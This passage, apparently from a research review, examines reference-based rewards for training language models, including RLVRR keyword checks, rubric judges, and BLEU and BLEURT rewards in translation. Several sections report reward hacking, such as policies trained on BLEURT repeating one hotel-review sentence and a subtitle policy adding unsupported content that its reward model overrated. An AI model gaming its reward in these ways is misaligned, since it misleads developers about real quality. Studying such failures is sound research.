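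Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, took a different approach to much longer texts, whole chapters of novels. Their policy reads a summary of the story so far, notes on the characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one, and then writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the original model computes the perplexity P of the real next chapter with and without the plan:

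improvement = 100 × (1 − P with plan / P without plan)

An improvement below 0.05% earns nothing, and the reward rises in steps to its maximum of 1 at an improvement of 2%. Because the copy is frozen, the policy can't raise its reward by learning to reproduce the chapter, as it can in VeriFree, and has to produce a better plan instead.

The training data were 1,004 chapters from 22 recent books. In pairwise comparisons, human readers preferred chapters based on the trained policy's plans to those from both untrained and fine-tuned models on almost all criteria. This is the best evidence that a likelihood reward can improve reasoning about long texts, although the synopsis makes the task easier by fixing the main events. An improvement of only 2% earns the full reward, which shows how little of a chapter's probability depends on its plan.

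## The case for turning the reference into checks

BLEU, embedding similarity and likelihood rewards compare an answer with the whole reference, so the reference's wording counts along with its facts. Supporters of checks treat the reference as a source of requirements for a good answer, all of which an answer in entirely different words could meet. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* gives the example that a reply to a harmful request should explain the risk, refuse, cite the relevant rule and offer a safer alternative.

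Checks give partial credit, unlike a yes-or-no verdict, so fewer GRPO groups end up with identical rewards. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained a model to rewrite search queries and found that sparse rewards left only about 6.5% of groups with a useful gradient. A finer-grained reward built from search results alone fixed this, but the policy improved at the task only after the researchers added criteria based on expert knowledge.

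Some developers turn the requirements into code, which takes little compute to run and always returns the same result for the same answer. Others write them as sentences and ask a language model whether the answer meets them.

### Keywords and style tests

Jiang and colleagues, nearly all of them at the Chinese company Huawei, chose code. They call their method RLVRR, short for reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards. Before training starts, GPT-4o-mini prepares the checks for each question:

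1. It reads the question alone and lists the key points that an answer must address.
2. It reads a reference and picks out keywords for each key point, each one or two words long. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference on average.
3. It does the same for two more references, which it has written for the same question.
4. It writes three to six short Python functions that test style, for example whether the answer has roughly the reference's length or uses headings as the reference does. Each function returns true or false and has a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

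The key points come from the question, so the reference supplies only the words that count as evidence for them.

In training, a program finds the keywords for key point m in the policy's answer y and lists them in order of appearance, repeats included. It does the same for the reference a. If Kₘ(y) and Kₘ(a) are the two lists and M is the number of key points, then

content = (1/M) × Σₘ LCS(Kₘ(a), Kₘ(y)) / max(|Kₘ(a)|, |Kₘ(y)|)

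where LCS is the same as in ROUGE-L, but counted in keywords. Dividing by the longer list lowers the score of an answer that omits keywords, and also of one that repeats them. With three references, each key point takes its best score over the three. The style score is the total weight of the tests that the answer passes, and the reward is the average of content and style.

Jiang and colleagues also run the checks on the references and drop a question if its reference scores below 0.7 on both keywords and style. This filter is weaker than it sounds, because a reference scores 1 on keywords whenever it contains all of them. As described, it removes a question only if the model listed many keywords that aren't in the reference and also wrote style tests that the reference fails.

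### The leaf example with two key points

Suppose the key points for the question about leaves are which pigment makes them green and what it does with light. From the reference "Leaves look green because chlorophyll reflects green light", the model might pick "chlorophyll" for the first point, and "reflects" and "green light" for the second.

The false answer, in which chlorophyll absorbs green light, contains "chlorophyll" and scores 1 on the pigment. It contains only "green light" on the light, so it scores 0.5 there. Its content score is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The correct answer, "Their pigment absorbs red and blue wavelengths but sends green back", contains none of the keywords and scores 0. With one reference, this reward therefore scores the false answer above the correct one, as ROUGE-L does.

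We can add the reference "Their pigment absorbs red and blue light and reflects green", with the keyword "pigment" for the first point and "absorbs", "red", "blue", "reflects" and "green" for the second. The correct answer then scores 1 on the first point and 4/5 on the second, or 0.9 overall. The false answer stays at 0.75, so the correct one moves ahead. Under ROUGE-L, the same extra reference left the false answer in the lead because it still shared filler words such as "leaves look green because" with the original reference.

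Keyword order can still cause errors. "Green light reflects off chlorophyll" is true and contains all three keywords of the original reference, but they are in the wrong order for the second point, so it scores 0.75, the same as the false answer.

### RLVRR against other rewards

Jiang and colleagues' figures for RLPR come from a larger experiment, where they trained Qwen2.5-7B with each of several rewards on the same 10,000 instructions. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 mini compares the policy's answer with one from an older GPT-4 model, and the score is the percentage of wins, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2. MT-Bench rates answers from 1 to 10. IFEval uses a program to test whether answers follow explicit instructions about format and wording, and FollowBench uses rules and a language model to test similar constraints.

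| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | IFEval | FollowBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.1 | 8.9 | 7.3 | 24.7 | 14.9 | 11.6 |
| Random rewards | 4.5 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 28.3 | 15.0 | 12.6 |
| BLEU | 19.9 | 44.1 | 7.8 | 39.5 | 46.8 | 31.6 |
| Judge with a checklist | 31.6 | 52.7 | 8.1 | 43.9 | 49.5 | 37.2 |
| Reward model | 32.8 | 53.5 | 8.2 | 43.2 | 49.0 | 37.3 |
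| RLVRR | 33.6 | 54.9 | 8.3 | 47.8 | 54.6 | 39.8 |

RLVRR has the best score in every column, and RLPR is just behind the reward model. The average is an unweighted mean of the five scores, so MT-Bench, with its ten-point scale, hardly affects it. More than four fifths of RLVRR's lead over the reward model comes from IFEval and FollowBench, which test whether a model follows explicit constraints. On the two benchmarks that compare whole answers, its leads are 0.8 and 1.4 points, and either could easily be due to chance.

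RLVRR's overall advantage recurs across models. It beat the reward model by 2.3 points with Qwen2.5-3B, by 1.9 with the developer-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, and by 2.0 with the tuned Llama-3.1-8B. BLEU lowered the Llama model's average from 40.9 to 39.4, while RLVRR raised it to 46.3.

On the 3-billion-parameter model, the complete reward gave an average of 31.1. Removing the content score lowered the average to 18.1, and removing the style tests lowered it to 28.3, close to the reward model's 28.8. Using one reference instead of three lowered the average by only 0.4 points. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the LCS formula with the plain share of keywords present, the average fell to 17.8. They attribute this to the policy writing long answers to collect keywords.

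The style tests mainly helped on benchmarks where GPT-4.1 mini grades whole answers. Removing them lowered scores by 6.8 points on Arena-Hard and 4.1 on AlpacaEval 2, but by 1.1 on each of the two constraint benchmarks. Good layout may make answers better, or the tests may have taught the policy a layout that the grader happens to score higher, since here too the references and the grader both come from OpenAI models. No human readers compared the answers.

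RLVRR is cheap and adds little training time. Jiang and colleagues estimate that preparing the extra references and all the checks for 10,000 questions cost $21.36, and scoring added 0.7% to the time of a training step, compared with 6% for the judge with a checklist. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small run in which a model judged answers against expert-written criteria, and the judging alone cost about $12 for some 320 training prompts.

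The code checks also combined well with ordinary mathematics training. A 3-billion-parameter policy trained on 5,000 mathematics problems with an answer checker and 5,000 open-ended instructions with RLVRR averaged 51.9 on six mathematics tests, the same as a policy trained on 10,000 mathematics problems alone. The mixed policy averaged 30.7 on the open-ended benchmarks, compared with 22.6 for the policy trained only on mathematics.

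### Written criteria and a judge

The checklist judge in that comparison follows *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the data company Scale AI. A strong model, either OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o, reads the question and the reference and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, such as "Identifies non-contrast helical CT scan as the most sensitive modality for ureteric stones". The instructions describe the reference as ideal "but not necessarily exhaustive" and tell the model to use it only as guidance, so it may add criteria of its own.

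Each criterion belongs to one of four categories, with a weight of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.8 for pitfalls, which are common mistakes to avoid. Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning the list into a reward. In the explicit version, a judge decides on each criterion separately, and the reward is

r = Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole list and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10.

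To see how much checks help, the most relevant comparison is with a judge that is given the reference and rates the answer from 1 to 10 by how well it compares. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 answers per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They ran one set of experiments on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions. They tested the medical models on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, in which a model grades health advice against criteria written by clinicians, and the science models on GPQA.

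| Reward | HealthBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without reference or criteria | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Judge comparing with the reference | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| Explicit criteria, written by GPT-4o | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Implicit criteria, written by GPT-4o | 31.9 | 36.6 |
| Implicit criteria, written by o3-mini | 31.1 | 38.6 |

The implicit version did about as well as direct comparison with the reference, and the explicit version did worse. GPQA scores varied by one to four points across repeated evaluations, so the differences between the better methods on GPQA mean little.

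A further experiment favoured the criteria more. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions instead, and tested on held-out questions from the same collection. The model scored 31.7 when it was trained with a judge that compared its answers with the reference, and 35.9 when it was trained with criteria that o3-mini wrote with the reference in view. Criteria written by people led to a slightly lower score of 34.8, and criteria that o3-mini wrote without the reference led to 32.0.

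Gunjal and colleagues write that even this weakest version "significantly surpasses" direct comparison, but a gap of 0.3 points doesn't support that. The 4.2-point advantage of criteria based on references is more convincing, though HealthBench suits the method because it marks answers with the same kind of list the policy was trained on. There was no comparable advantage on GPQA, which is multiple-choice.

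The comparison also helps measure the reference's contribution, since the score fell by 3.9 points when o3-mini wrote criteria without it. In a related experiment without references, criteria from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2, against 32.4 for o3-mini, so a better model recovered about half of the loss. Even Qwen-7B, the smallest model used to write criteria, reached 31.9. Much of the value of this reward therefore comes from knowledge already in the model that writes the criteria, and only part from the reference.

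### A conflicting result

*ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison on a broader dataset. Starting from web documents, a model wrote about 100,000 questions in ten areas, each with a reference and about 11 weighted criteria. Li, Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on these data with each of four rewards and tested it on seven benchmarks, from arithmetic to writing. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures and leaves out IFEval.

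| Reward | HealthBench | IFEval | Average of seven | Average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 44.4 | 34.2 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| Same general criteria for every question | 46.0 | 45.7 | 51.8 | 52.8 |
| Judge comparing with the reference | 50.1 | 10.5 | 46.3 | 52.2 |
| Criteria for each question | 41.5 | 54.9 | 52.7 | 52.3 |

On HealthBench, the judge with the reference beat the criteria by 8.7 points, the opposite of what Gunjal and colleagues found in their second experiment. The way the criteria are combined may explain much of this difference. Li, Bao and colleagues add up separate verdicts on individual criteria, as in the explicit version that Gunjal and colleagues tested. In both studies, this method did worse on health advice than asking a judge to rate the answer against the reference.

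The criteria win on average only because of IFEval. Without it, all four rewards are within a point of each other. The collapse to 10.5 is still a serious failure, since continuing to train the model on the source documents gave 39.4. Li, Bao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the fact that IFEval depends on meeting explicit constraints, not on matching one answer. A policy might, for example, have learned to imitate the references' general style whatever format the user asked for. They don't test this explanation, and the collapse seems too large for a reward that merely ignored the constraints.

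### What goes missing

A list of separate requirements drops the connections between them. A good explanation shows why one fact leads to another, and an answer can contain every fact without showing this. RLVRR's keywords lose even more, since "reflects" counts the same in "reflects green light" and "never reflects green light". Its code measures length and layout. Jiang and colleagues argue that the keywords implicitly capture tone, but they give no evidence.

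Adding up the criteria also hides which ones an answer failed. Suppose a question has two essential criteria worth 1 each, an important one worth 0.7 and an optional one worth 0.3. An answer that meets only the two essential criteria scores 2/3. An answer that misses an essential safety warning but meets everything else also scores (1 + 0.7 + 0.3)/3 = 2/3, even though an answer that lacks an essential criterion is invalid under the instructions for writing the rubrics. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to fixed points. They estimate the quality of each answer from its pattern of passes and failures, using how well each criterion separates the answers in the current group. This raised their policy's average criterion score by 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO.

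Mistakes outside the list are harder to fix. If an answer about a sprained ankle recommends antibiotics, no criterion lowers its score unless the criteria's writer anticipated that mistake. Pitfall criteria are meant to catch such mistakes, but they had no measurable benefit in one of Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, where leaving them out changed the HealthBench score from 37.2 to 38.4. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes a policy will make.

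With written criteria the reward also depends on the judge. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B on Gunjal and colleagues' data with five different judges, and the resulting scores varied substantially. Giving more weight to confident judges, and leaving out answers on which the judges disagreed strongly, beat the best single judge, while simply averaging the judges didn't. Gunjal and colleagues had hoped that criteria would make the choice of judge matter less, but their evidence for this is thin. Across four judges, the policies' scores ranged from 25.0 to 27.9 with criteria, only slightly narrower than the range of 22.0 to 25.4 without them.

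Judging also takes a lot of compute. With an average of 7.5 criteria and 16 answers per question, the explicit version needs about 120 verdicts each time a question comes up in training. A smaller judge may be enough. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge and reached a criterion score of 0.643. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts led to a score of 0.594 and took 10.7 times as long.

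### Whether keyword checks are still matching

RLVRR's content score is closely related to ROUGE-L, although Jiang and colleagues present their method as a break with similarity scores. If there were one key point and every word of the reference were a keyword, the content score would be the LCS divided by the length of the longer text, whereas ROUGE-L F1 divides the LCS by the average of the two lengths. RLVRR differs mainly in that it ignores about 85% of the reference and scores each key point separately.

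Choosing the words carefully helps, but most of the content score's benefit comes from rewarding answers that share words with a good reference, which BLEU also does. Without a content score, Jiang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter policy averaged 18.1. It averaged 27.0 when they picked 15% of the reference's words at random, after removing common words such as "the". A standard formula that prefers distinctive words gave 27.4, and the language model's choice gave 31.1, so random words achieved about two thirds of the language model's gain. With the style tests removed, the keyword score still beat BLEU by 28.3 to 23.8, so sharing selected words is a better signal than sharing word sequences.

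The style tests also reward matching, since an answer passes by having about the same length and layout as the reference. When a question asks for a table, the layout is a real requirement. For most questions, length and layout only reflect the habits of whoever wrote the reference, and an answer half as long might be better. Allowing a wide range of lengths reduces this problem, and GPT-4o-mini is instructed to allow one.

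Written criteria come closer to the original idea. The instructions behind *ARES* forbid criteria that demand particular wording, except where the task is about wording, so a paraphrase should pass. A criterion can still be too narrow if its writer turns one good approach from the reference into a requirement. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study whether the policy can exploit the judge.

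### Checklists built without reference answers

Some checklist rewards don't use a reference. *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, ACL 2026) trains a model to write long answers from web pages that a search system finds. It uses 10,000 questions from ELI5, the Reddit collection used to test PrefBERT, but discards the human answers to avoid fitting the policy to short answers from a single point of view.

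For each question, a model extracts short factual statements, called nuggets, from every retrieved page and merges them into one checklist. The reward is the share of the checklist that the answer covers, and it shrinks once the answer exceeds a set length. The resulting policy recalled 72.8% of the expected facts on the LongFact benchmark, compared with 63.2% for the best fine-tuned model. Wang and colleagues didn't compare their reward with one based on the discarded answers, so it's unclear whether discarding them helped.

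*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* also takes its criteria from source material, about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The judge can consult these documents, but the policy never sees them. Training on these criteria improved Llama-3.1-8B on four reasoning tests unrelated to the documents. This approach avoids relying on a single expert's wording and omissions, but it needs documents that contain the answer, and such documents rarely exist for a request for a poem or personal advice.

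## Whether higher scores meant better translations and summaries

Sceptics about reference-based rewards accept that a score can match people's judgement of ordinary outputs, but doubt that it still does after a model has been trained to raise it. Researchers measure the match on outputs not chosen for their scores, while training favours whatever scores highest, including outputs whose scores are too high.

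How much this matters depends on the errors in the score. Suppose a score is the sum of an output's true quality and an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of any rise in the score then comes from quality and half from error, so a policy trained on this score still improves, but at half the apparent rate. If the score instead greatly overrates a few bad outputs and the policy finds them, the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimization.

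Machine translation has the longest record of tests, because researchers trained translation systems on BLEU years before anyone used it for general questions. Even when nobody has trained on a metric, its scores may not correlate with human judgement. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) cites a 2020 analysis by Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn of a translation competition. When only the few best systems were compared, the correlation of almost all automatic metrics with human judgement fell to zero or below.

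### Google's test with human raters

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, first trained their model in the ordinary way, by raising the probability of reference translations. When that stopped helping, they added reinforcement learning. Because BLEU works badly on single sentences, they used a variant called GLEU, which counts all runs of one to four words together:

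GLEU = min( matches / n-grams in the answer, matches / n-grams in the reference )

Taking the smaller of the two means an answer can't raise its score by padding or omission. The ordinary training objective also kept a small weight, to stabilise training.

For single models, BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92 on English to French. On English to German it fell from 24.67 to 24.60, although it had risen by about 0.4 on the development set. For the human test, Wu, Schuster and colleagues combined eight models into one system and had raters fluent in both languages score the French translations of 500 English sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

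| Translations | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | not given | 4.82 |

BLEU rose by 0.81, but the human rating fell by 0.02. Wu, Schuster and colleagues gave three possible reasons: the sample was small, the gain in BLEU may have been too slight for raters to notice, and BLEU may not match how people perceive quality.

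The table allows a rough check of the first two. Replacing the phrase-based system with the neural one raised BLEU by 3.35 points and the human rating by 0.59, or about 0.18 per BLEU point. At that rate, reinforcement learning should have raised the rating by about 0.14. The paper doesn't report how much ratings varied, but if the difference between a sentence's two ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error over 500 sentences would be about 0.045, and raters would very probably have detected a gain of 0.14. The rate may not carry over to reinforcement learning, but then a BLEU point gained by training on BLEU improved translations less for readers than one gained by building a better system, as the sceptics claim.

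Some of the gain in BLEU reflected better translation. Google's system normally corrected for sentence length when choosing its output, and penalised translations that skipped part of the source. On the development set, these corrections raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4 for the ordinary model, but only from 32.0 to 32.2 for the model trained with reinforcement learning. Wu, Schuster and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning had already taught the model to translate the whole sentence. That is an improvement, but the simpler corrections gave the ordinary model much of the same benefit.

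Because of the human ratings, they left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's own production data.

### Whether the reward caused the gain

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, questioned whether BLEU gains come from rewarding better translations. Training a German-to-English system with a BLEU reward raised its BLEU from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every translation, BLEU rose to 30.72.

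A constant reward contains no information, and its average effect on the policy is zero. But a real training run draws only a few samples, in this case one at a time. Each update raises the probability of the words the policy drew, which are usually words that were already likely. The policy's choices therefore become more concentrated, which Choshen and colleagues call the peakiness effect. The entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, which is lower when a few words take most of the probability, fell from 3.45 to 2.82 after training with the BLEU reward. Choshen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which concentrating a model's choices improved its text without any reward.

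They also argued that training rarely corrects a mistake. In a simulation with about 30,000 possible tokens, the correct one earned a reward of 2, the ten that the model initially favoured earned 1, and the rest earned nothing. The correct token became the most probable within 100,000 steps only if the model had initially ranked it second. When the real translation system's first choice was wrong, the correct token ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

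Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the comparison under more conditions. They tested translation of German talks into English, starting from two models, one already trained on such talks and the other on a more general collection. The table shows BLEU scores.

| Training | Model that knew this kind of text | Model that didn't |
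|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus the average of past rewards | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training with BLEU | 34.68 | 27.08 |

On the unfamiliar text, the constant reward concentrated the model's choices more than any of the informative rewards did, but BLEU didn't change. This concentration alone therefore can't explain the gains in the right-hand column. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that drawing more varied samples moved correct words up from the lowest ranks, which weakens the claim that training can't correct real mistakes.

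They suggest that Choshen and colleagues saw no difference between the rewards because their model had little left to learn from text it had already been trained on. This explains why an informative reward added little, but not why a constant reward added 0.41 points in one laboratory and 0.01 in the other.

Minimum risk training, the last row of the table, was a standard way to train translation systems on a metric. The policy produces a handful of candidate translations y₁, y₂ and so on, and the method shares out a total probability of 1 among them alone:

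Q(yᵢ) = π(yᵢ | x)^α / Σⱼ π(yⱼ | x)^α

where α controls how evenly the shares are spread. It then raises the average reward under these shares, and the gradient works out as

α × Σᵢ Q(yᵢ) × ( r(yᵢ) − r̄ ) × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where r̄ is that average. Candidates above the average become more probable and those below it less probable, much as under GRPO. Choshen and colleagues prove that the method doesn't maximise the expected reward over all possible translations. In their example the best parameter value is 0.25 and the method settles near 0.295. The expected reward there is 0.5605 instead of 0.5625, so the loss is tiny, though they point out that other examples can push the parameter arbitrarily far from the best value. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments the method still did best.

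The formula also shows why the constant-reward result matters less today. If all rewards are equal, every r(yᵢ) − r̄ is zero, so the model doesn't change. The same is true of the group advantage in GRPO. Random rewards don't cancel out, but they had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B in Chang and colleagues' *BLEUBERI* experiments.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer therefore make a good case that the reward affects the score. But they measured every result in BLEU, which was also their training reward, and had no people rate the translations. Their work therefore did not answer Google's question of whether readers would notice the improvement.

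### Training on a metric that had learned from people

One response was to look for a better metric than BLEU. BLEURT is a learned metric, trained first to predict several automatic scores on artificial examples and then to predict human ratings of competition translations. Shu and colleagues used it as a reward for translation from German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English. The policy produced ten candidates for each sentence, and each update widened the gap between the candidates with the highest and lowest BLEURT scores.

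The average BLEURT score rose by 11% to 80%, depending on the language. BLEU fell for three of the four languages, most steeply for Japanese, from 28.81 to 20.75. When a smoothed version of BLEU was the reward instead, BLEU rose by less than one point in every language.

Shu and colleagues then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare translations without knowing which model had produced them. For each pair of models, they used 50 sentences in each of three languages, and three workers judged each pair of translations. The table shows the percentage of sentences on which a majority preferred the first model, followed by the percentage for the second. Most of the rest were ties. Adequacy is whether the translation keeps the original meaning, and coverage is whether anything is missing.

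| Comparison | Adequacy | Coverage | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-trained against starting model | 24 to 22 | 23 to 17 | 21 to 21 |
| BLEU-trained against starting model | 26 to 16 | 22 to 16 | 21 to 17 |
| BLEURT-trained against BLEU-trained | 27 to 23 | 25 to 22 | 23 to 23 |

The paper concludes that training on BLEURT tends to improve adequacy and coverage, which is a generous reading of the results. With about 150 sentences per comparison, the difference between 24% and 22% on adequacy is three sentences. The lead in coverage is about nine sentences, and chance would often produce one that large. The widest margin over the starting model was on adequacy and came from training on BLEU, although the paper set out to improve on BLEU.

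The ratings suggest that a large drop in BLEU needn't mean much worse translation. On Japanese, where BLEU had dropped by more than a quarter, workers found the BLEURT-trained model's translations more adequate on 26% of sentences and the starting model's on 29%. However, the workers didn't have to know the source language. They compared each translation with the reference, so their ratings also partly measure agreement with the reference.

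Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations on which BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. In one example they constructed, two translations differed only in the wrong surname they gave a basketball player, yet BLEURT scored them very differently. A policy could exploit this kind of scoring error with enough training.

### One hotel review for 689 sentences

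Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* that training a translation system to score higher on a metric can fail to improve its translations. They used minimum risk training to test the metrics. If a metric is sound, training on it should also raise the scores from other metrics, or at least not sharply lower them. They tested six metrics in seven settings, since one of them, UniTE, can work with or without the source sentence. The systems translated German, Chinese and Finnish to and from English.

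On English to German, training on BLEURT raised BLEURT by 15% but reduced BLEU to zero, because the policy had stopped translating. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same German text praising a hotel's location and helpful staff. For another 386, it produced a version that differs in one capital letter, so the two texts cover more than a third of the test set. Both contain a made-up German word that means roughly "helphelpful". BLEURT gave the text 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when the reference was a wish for sunshine. Yan, Wang and colleagues call such texts universal translations because they score well against any reference.

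Training on BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, failed in a similar way. In German-to-English translation, the policy's most common output was the word "Mallorca!" repeated many times.

Yan, Wang and colleagues identify two causes. The first is bias in the training data. The German–English collection contains many hotel reviews, so the translation model easily produces similar sentences, and a policy can only learn to repeat what it sometimes produces. The second is BLEURT's own training data, which also comes from translation and includes many program-generated examples. They suspect that this made BLEURT score the same kind of sentence too highly. Training again without the hotel reviews would directly test this explanation.

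The other cause is that BARTScore gives high scores to text that is easy to generate, and repetition is easy to generate. After a switch to a version that measures how probable the reference is given the translation, the policy found endings it could attach to a correct translation without lowering the score. Likelihood rewards may be open to similar exploits, although they use the policy's own probabilities rather than a separate model's.

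BLEURT's failure depended on the target language. When the systems translated into English, training on BLEURT also raised scores on COMET and UniTE, two other learned metrics, and the outputs didn't collapse. Shu and colleagues studied only translation into English, which probably explains why they found no meaningless outputs.

Whether higher scores meant better translations also depended on the length of training. When Yan, Wang and colleagues trained on each metric separately for English to German, BLEURT kept rising for 5,750 steps, while COMET and UniTE peaked within about 600. Early in the BLEURT run, before the collapse, COMET and UniTE improved along with BLEURT. Yan, Wang and colleagues followed common practice and kept the version of the policy that scored highest on the metric they were training on, which in the BLEURT run was the version that wrote hotel reviews.

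They tried two remedies on this language pair. The first mixes ordinary training on the reference into the objective:

loss = λ × (minimum risk loss) + (1 − λ) × (ordinary loss on the reference)

The ordinary loss takes every word into account, so it penalizes a policy that ignores the source. With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and the other metrics not trained on human judgments stayed stable, and the learned metrics rose.

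The second remedy is to train on a combination of two metrics, so that a bad output has to score well on both to be rewarded. Combining BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET removed the repeated sentences. Yan, Wang and colleagues measured this by the entropy of the outputs, which for 3,003 sentences is at most log₂ 3003, or 11.55, when every sentence is different. The reference translations and both combinations reached this maximum, while the policy trained on BLEURT alone scored 6.58. Combining BLEURT with COMET also raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%.

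The evidence for these remedies is weaker than the evidence for the failure. Anyone can tell that a hotel review is a bad translation of a sentence about politics, but it takes human raters to confirm that a 14.5% rise in COMET meant better translations, and the study had none. UniTE doesn't provide independent confirmation, because Yan, Wang and colleagues found that metrics built on the same pretrained network, as COMET and UniTE are, tend to rise together. They acknowledge that their method can't detect a flaw shared by all the metrics.

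### Language models as translators

The systems in these studies were small networks built only for translation. In 2025, researchers began to apply the newer recipe to general language models. *MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on about 13,000 examples of translation between English and Chinese, sampling eight translations per sentence. The reward was BLEU, COMETKiwi, or the sum of the two. BLEU compares a translation with a reference, while COMETKiwi, a neural network trained on human ratings, receives only the source sentence and the translation. The paper evaluated the models on both metrics and on XCOMET, a learned metric that uses a reference. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on English to Chinese.

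| Reward | BLEU (reference) | COMETKiwi (no reference) | XCOMET (reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| BLEU and COMETKiwi | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 41.13 | 69.01 | 75.43 |

The BLEU reward raised BLEU by nine points and barely changed the two learned metrics. From Chinese to English, it raised BLEU by more than five points but lowered both learned metrics by about three. For the model with 3 billion parameters, which started from lower scores, the BLEU reward raised all three measures from Chinese to English. This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that, on general instructions, BLEU helped most on the prompts that scored lowest before training.

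Feng and colleagues say their 7-billion-parameter model is on a par with GPT-4o because it averaged 62.25 over the three measures, against 61.86 for GPT-4o. But it was trained with two of those measures as its reward. The model trained on COMETKiwi alone beat the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet on XCOMET, by 79.37 to 78.24, but its BLEU score ended eight points lower than it started. It may have learned to translate better in words that the references don't use. Or it may have learned habits that COMETKiwi overrates, and that XCOMET also overrates because it belongs to the same family of metrics. All the evaluations were automatic, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

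The clearest recent case of a score rising while quality fell is in *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The team, at the Chinese video company Bilibili, wanted to translate colloquial, often fragmentary subtitles from Chinese into English. They trained a reward model to prefer GPT-4o's translations to those of the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, and it distinguished the two 99.5% of the time. The reward model scores a translation without a reference, so the GPT-4o translations were used only to train it.

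Under GRPO, the policy's reward rose steadily. But when Li, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o itself grade the translations, the gap between the policy's translations and the strong ones narrowed at first and then widened. The policy had learned to add content that wasn't in the source, and the reward model scored these additions highly. Li, Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's training data, which was based on the untrained policy's mistakes rather than the different ones the policy was now making.

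Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the policy's newest translations after each round of policy training. On subtitles, GPT-4o's average grade rose from 3.13 for the untrained model to 3.68 after the second round, above the 3.46 of a fine-tuned model. After the third round it fell to 3.53, although COMETKiwi rose from 66.27 to 66.49. GPT-4o may grade translations higher when they resemble its own, but this bias would probably affect both rounds alike, so it doesn't easily explain the fall.

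In a second set of experiments on news and similar text with genuine references, they trained the reward model to predict BLEU as well as preferences. From English to Chinese, BLEU rose in each of the three rounds, from 34.76 to 39.39, and COMETKiwi rose from 69.12 to 72.60. Without BLEU prediction, COMETKiwi also rose, but BLEU fell from 33.34 to 30.14. As in Yan, Wang and colleagues' experiments, combining an overlap score with a learned one kept both from falling. Because the reward included both BLEU and a learned score, these results show only that the policy satisfied both measures.

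Human raters have sometimes favoured systems trained with reference-based rewards. They did so in Wieting and colleagues' translation study of embedding similarity, though its systems were far weaker than current language models. Outside translation, the best supporting evidence is the human comparison in *BLEUBERI*.

### Summaries

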